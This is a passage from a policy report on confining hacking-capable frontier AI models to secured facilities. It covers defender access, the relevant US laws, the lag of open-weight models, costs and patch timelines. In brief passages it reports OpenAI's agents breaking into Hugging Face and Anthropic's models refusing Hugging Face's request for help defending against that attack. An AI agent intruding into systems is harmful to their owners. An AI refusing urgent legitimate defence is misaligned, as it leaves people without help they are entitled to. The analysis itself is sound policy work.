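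The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the most practical suggestions. It points out that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and judges whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, carry out independent assessments in their own secure facilities. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. Cleared officials would still make the final decisions. The extra step would take time, but the centres already have the staff and contracts. Publishing the criteria would cost almost nothing and reveal little, since knowing that power grid operators are eligible would not help an attacker.

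### Favouring defenders

All these programmes apply an idea that IAPS calls differential access, which means controlling who can use a model so that defenders benefit more than attackers. Attackers will probably get similar capabilities eventually, so the aim is to give defenders time to repair their software first.

That head start protects more people if the partners are well chosen. When the maker of a browser or an operating system fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people outside the programme. IAPS suggests judging a defender by how much others depend on it and how well it could secure a dangerous tool. The large technology firms on the Glasswing list do well on both criteria.

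Small but important organisations do badly on the second test. A rural hospital is critical to the people near it and may have only one person looking after its computers. It needs help more than Microsoft does, but it is also a much riskier place to put a powerful hacking model. The June executive order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get better tools, including covered models where appropriate, but does not explain how these organisations would keep the models safe.

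Some defenders will also need help before anyone has approved them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to deal with the attack, but the models refused, so it turned to an open Chinese model. Hugging Face is well known in the industry, and if even it lacked access when it was attacked, an ordinary company would be unlikely to have it. A developer could reduce this problem by keeping an emergency desk that can confirm an attack and raise a customer's access within an hour, though attackers might try to fool it.

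Unfairness between competitors is harder to avoid. Early access to a powerful model is worth money, and JPMorganChase had it when most other banks did not. The developer also has a financial interest in whom it approves. Forlini reported that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. A bank that buys a lot of AI might therefore be approved more easily than one that doesn't. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but it can't be ruled out while the lists of approved customers are secret.

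Letting the government choose removes that conflict of interest but creates another, because officials can favour firms that support them or punish those that don't. The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models when it issued the June order. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, described the approvals as "No law. No process. No oversight." A law with published criteria, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal would address most of her complaint. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted some role for the government but objected to how it has used that role.

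The case for favouring defenders is strong when the advantage is brief and goes mainly to those whose repairs protect everyone else. It weakens each month the restriction lasts, because the excluded defenders fall further behind and the approved firms get used to their privilege. A closed facility would face the same disputes about who deserves access, and it would have fewer places to offer.

IAPS describes one arrangement that would suit a closed facility. A government or developer would keep the most capable model to itself, with very few users, and offer to test other organisations' defences as a service. A hospital, for example, would send in a copy of its software and settings and receive a list of repairs, without using the model itself or needing clearance or specialist staff. However, it would have to trust the operator with a complete description of its weaknesses, and some hospitals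 abroad would refuse if the operator were an intelligence agency.

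## How long a restriction could last: legal powers and rival models

A developer can choose to confine its own model to a secured building, because no US law requires it to sell access. The government would need legal authority to force an unwilling developer to do the same, and no existing statute governs where people may use an AI model. Officials would have to adapt laws written for documents, bombs, patents, exports and factories. Even a valid order would be effective only until someone outside US control offered a similar model.

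### Laws about secrets

The rules for classifying information come closest to a legal model for restricting AI use to secured facilities. *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets four conditions for classification. An authorised official must make the decision and be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do. The information must belong to a listed category and be "owned by, produced by or for, or … under the control of" the government.

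A model could easily fit one of the order's categories, which include cryptology and the vulnerabilities of infrastructure. But under the order, officials can't classify a company's own model or discoveries unless a contract gives the government control of them. If an agency trained its own version of a commercial model on secret documents, it could classify that version, but the original would stay unclassified. The order also forbids officials to classify basic research that isn't clearly related to national security, or to use classification to restrain competition.

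The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information regardless of who owns it. The Act defines "restricted data" as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of their nuclear material, and the use of that material for energy, unless the government has declassified it. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that such information is secret from the moment anyone creates it. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate designed a bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work. Three years later the government won an injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after others published similar material, so no higher court decided whether the law is compatible with free speech.

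Zhang and Henderson think a model's answers could violate the Act. With a closed model, only the answer might be secret, and the developer can filter it. With an open-weight model, the weights themselves might be secret, because filtering is so difficult after release. The Act is the strongest existing legal power over a private company's model, but it covers only nuclear information. It would not cover a model that was dangerous because it could find software flaws or design a virus.

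The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to private property. It made permanent the Patent Office's wartime power to issue secrecy orders, which the office can use whenever publishing an application would be "detrimental to the national security". Orders last up to a year and are renewable, and the inventor can claim compensation. An order restrains speech, but the inventor's objection is weaker than a magazine's because the inventor asked the government for a monopoly. The Act has little effect on AI because developers generally keep their weights and best training methods as trade secrets rather than apply for patents.

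### Laws about trade and production

The government used its export control power against Anthropic in June 2026. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes the things this power might cover. Model weights fit best, because they are technology that someone could send abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreign employee in California already counts as an export to that employee's country. A model's dangerous answers might also qualify, because the regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item.

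Export rules may not cover ordinary remote use. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The regulations also distinguish source code, which people can read, from object code, which computers run. Giving object code to a foreigner in the United States isn't an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes work back from it to the source. By the same reasoning, conversations with a model shouldn't all count as exports just because a customer might use them to distil it. The June letter relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but it covered foreign nationals of every country. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the letter.

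In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let Commerce regulate remote access to controlled items, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* describes the bill as targeting advanced chips that Chinese users can't buy but can rent through the cloud. For the bill to cover a model, Commerce would still have to make that model a controlled item, and in May 2025 it rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on its control list.

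Officials like export law because it is fast. The Commerce Department can send a single company an "is informed" letter that takes effect immediately, and it has done so fairly regularly about chips bound for China, according to Just Security. But the power applies to foreigners, so it could stop a Canadian from using a model, or require a licence before a facility admitted her, but it couldn't stop an American from using the same model at home.

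The Defense Production Act of 1950 applies to Americans. It lets the president put the government's orders ahead of everyone else's and allocate services "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as national defence requires. Read literally, this might let the president reserve a model's whole capacity for approved users in approved buildings. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) explains that the priority power is routine, but that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when the government rationed copper and aluminium.

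A court might well refuse such a reading. Under the major questions doctrine, judges expect clear words from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic importance. A company would probably also demand compensation under the Fifth Amendment for its lost sales. The Act also needs periodic renewal. Most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, and a House bill proposed extending them for five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. Any order issued under them after that date depends on Congress having renewed them.

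### What a new law could require

A new statute would be a firmer basis than any of these. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider how courts might treat a law requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model. They expect judges to protect as speech the algorithms that researchers write and discuss, but not the weights, which are instructions to a machine. Their main precedent, a 1990s dispute over an encryption program called Snuffle, isn't binding, so courts could rule differently. Mark and Scher also favour restrictions, so they may be more confident than a neutral lawyer would be.

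Prior restraint, the legal term for stopping speech before it happens, can take the form of a ban or a licensing system. To ban the publication of AI research, the government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A licensing system with proper procedures would face an easier test. A facility-only law should count mostly as licensing, because it regulates where people run a machine.

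Reviewing what users take out is a harder problem, because officials who decide which pages may leave the building are restraining speech, and some of those pages may contain a user's own mathematics. The government could ask users to accept the review in advance, as CIA officers do. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against Frank Snepp, a former officer who had published a book without submitting it for review. A private operator that set its own rules wouldn't face this problem, since the First Amendment restricts only the government.

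Mark and Scher worry more that a regulation taking 18 months to write could arrive after rivals had matched the model that prompted it. Congress could instead set the procedure in advance and let an agency choose which models to restrict. It could also make each restriction expire. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes a time limit on the White House's reviews, after which release would be the default.

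### The rules for dangerous germs

American laboratories already work under a similar law. Since the anthrax letters of 2001, companies and universities have had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture to hold any of several dozen "select agents", including anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin. A laboratory must appoint a responsible official, submit security and emergency plans, and admit inspectors. Its registration covers only specified rooms and work.

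The FBI checks whether anyone who will have access has criminal convictions, uses drugs or is otherwise legally barred. A laboratory needs approval before sending a sample elsewhere and must report a loss immediately. After the case against Bruce Ivins, the government added continuing checks on people who work with the most dangerous agents.

The government can impose all of this without owning the germs. The rules also treat foreigners more sensibly than the June directive did, because they exclude nationals of a few countries the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism but let most other foreigners apply.

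If the rules for dangerous biological agents were copied to AI, they would license whoever holds a model's weights and the building that houses them. Their treatment of remote customers is less clear. The rules count people as having access if they can carry, use or manipulate a biological agent, and a customer at home uses a model without possessing it. Congress would have to say whether remote use counts as access. It would also need a workable list of restricted models. A microbiologist can identify anthrax, but a model's place on the list would depend on test scores that a small update might change.

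Registration doesn't guarantee competence either. In 2015 a private laboratory found live anthrax in a sample that the army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had shipped as dead. Dugway had been making the same mistake for about a decade, and its shipments had reached all 50 states.

### How far behind the rivals are

American licences do not bind Chinese companies that publish their weights, and Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* reported that in August the administration was considering extending its vetting framework to open models, but the framework is voluntary and so covers only developers who cooperate.

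Researchers usually measure an open model's lag as the time since a closed model first performed as well. The most careful public measurement for hacking is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

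Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap between open and closed models at 6 to 7 months for hacking in October 2026, when the newer GLM-5.3 led the open models. The difference from AISI's figures is small enough that the choice of tests could explain it, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

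Epoch AI found that open models lagged in general ability by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. In the same data, a Chinese closed model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max, scored slightly below the open Kimi K2.6. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can prepare for public tests, so the longer figure may be more accurate.

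There is much less evidence on biology. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other skills, and a policy that assumed a six-month lead in virus design would be based on a guess.

### What a restriction really buys

Confining a model to a building should delay wider access to its abilities by roughly the time rivals need to catch up, provided that every company near the front does the same. OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5 over its API 16 days after Anthropic announced the restricted Mythos Preview, and AISI counts both among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. GPT-5.5 still had OpenAI's safeguards, but a facility-only rule covering just Anthropic would have delayed customers' remote access to a comparable model by about two weeks.

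The lag also describes past models, and AISI says its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. A restriction could last longer than the measured lag for two other reasons. Developers often have a model for months before they release it, and the usual measurements start at release. Facility-only use would also make distillation much harder, which would slow any rival that had relied on copying a model's answers.

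A theft would shorten the delay. Suppose rivals need six months to catch up, and a foreign state has a one-in-five chance of stealing the weights during that time, equally likely on any day. The expected delay for that state is 5.4 months, but in a bad case it could have the model within a week. A state that steals a model has good reason not to publish it, though, so criminals might still have to wait the full six months.

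### The price of a month

The following example is hypothetical. It takes the earlier estimates of $84 million a year for 1,000 secured seats and $8.4 billion for 100,000, and divides each by the months of delay that a single restricted model gains:

cost per month of delay = yearly cost ÷ months gained

The middle column adds a loss that the seat prices leave out, on the assumption that the restriction shuts out a million people who would each have gained $1,000 from the model.

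| Months gained | 1,000 seats | 1,000 seats, plus losses to people shut out | 100,000 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $21 million | $271 million | $2.1 billion |
| 7 | $12 million | $155 million | $1.2 billion |
| 10 | $8.4 million | $108 million | $840 million |

The losses outside the facility are much larger than the cost of the facility itself, and they are also the least certain figure in the table. If a new restricted model replaced the old one each time rivals caught up, the facility would be useful all year and 1,000 seats would cost $7 million a month, regardless of how quickly they did so. But the million people outside would never get the newest model.

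Estimates of the worldwide damage from WannaCry reach about $4 billion. The restriction in the middle column costs about $1.1 billion in total, so it would pay for itself if it cut the chance of one such attack by 27 percentage points. It would have to prevent the attack rather than delay it, because an attack four months later would do nearly as much harm.

### What an international agreement would need

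A longer restriction would require other countries, above all China, to stop their companies from publishing equally dangerous models. Governments would also need a way to check one another's compliance. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, and for AI the obvious one is the supply of advanced chips.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how an agreement could use security hardware built into AI chips. Each chip would carry a tamper-resistant processor that could prove what the chip had been doing or enforce limits on its use. Countries would have to trust the design, so they might develop it together or use two security processors, one from each bloc. International staff would monitor the factories. A registry would track chips and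 data centres, including older chips without the processor, and intelligence agencies would look for cheating.

Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 sabotaged devices, but only a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a single sabotaged device, which Aarne and Petrie say may be enough to extract a model. They accept that small amounts of unregistered computing would escape the system, but think it could still govern the training of the most powerful models. Keeping a finished model inside a building is harder, because 16 chips could run a copy in the earlier sizing example, and a registry is unlikely to cover every group of 16.

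### Whether a few months are enough

The opposing view is that a short restriction is enough, because defenders can use the time to fix their software. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. Mozilla made 271 fixes in one month, which suggests that a well-staffed team with early access can do a great deal in four months.

But fixes take time to reach users, as WannaCry's victims found. If half of a browser's remaining unpatched users install an update each month, 6 per cent are still exposed after four months and fewer than 1 per cent after seven. If half of the remaining users of hospital equipment are updated every six months, 63 per cent are still exposed after four months and 45 per cent after seven.

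Publishing a fix can also help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open model half a year behind the best closed ones, had built working exploits from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Mozilla could shorten the period of danger by publishing and shipping its fixes at the same time, but that would not help a hospital that waits months to install them.

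Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to defend itself in July, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic, Papadatos, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The patching example supports both of them, for different kinds of software. A few months may be enough for products that update themselves, including the browsers and phones most people use. That is too little time for much of the equipment in hospitals and power stations, and even less adequate for biology. The fastest new vaccine in history, against Covid-19, took almost 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to its first authorisation.
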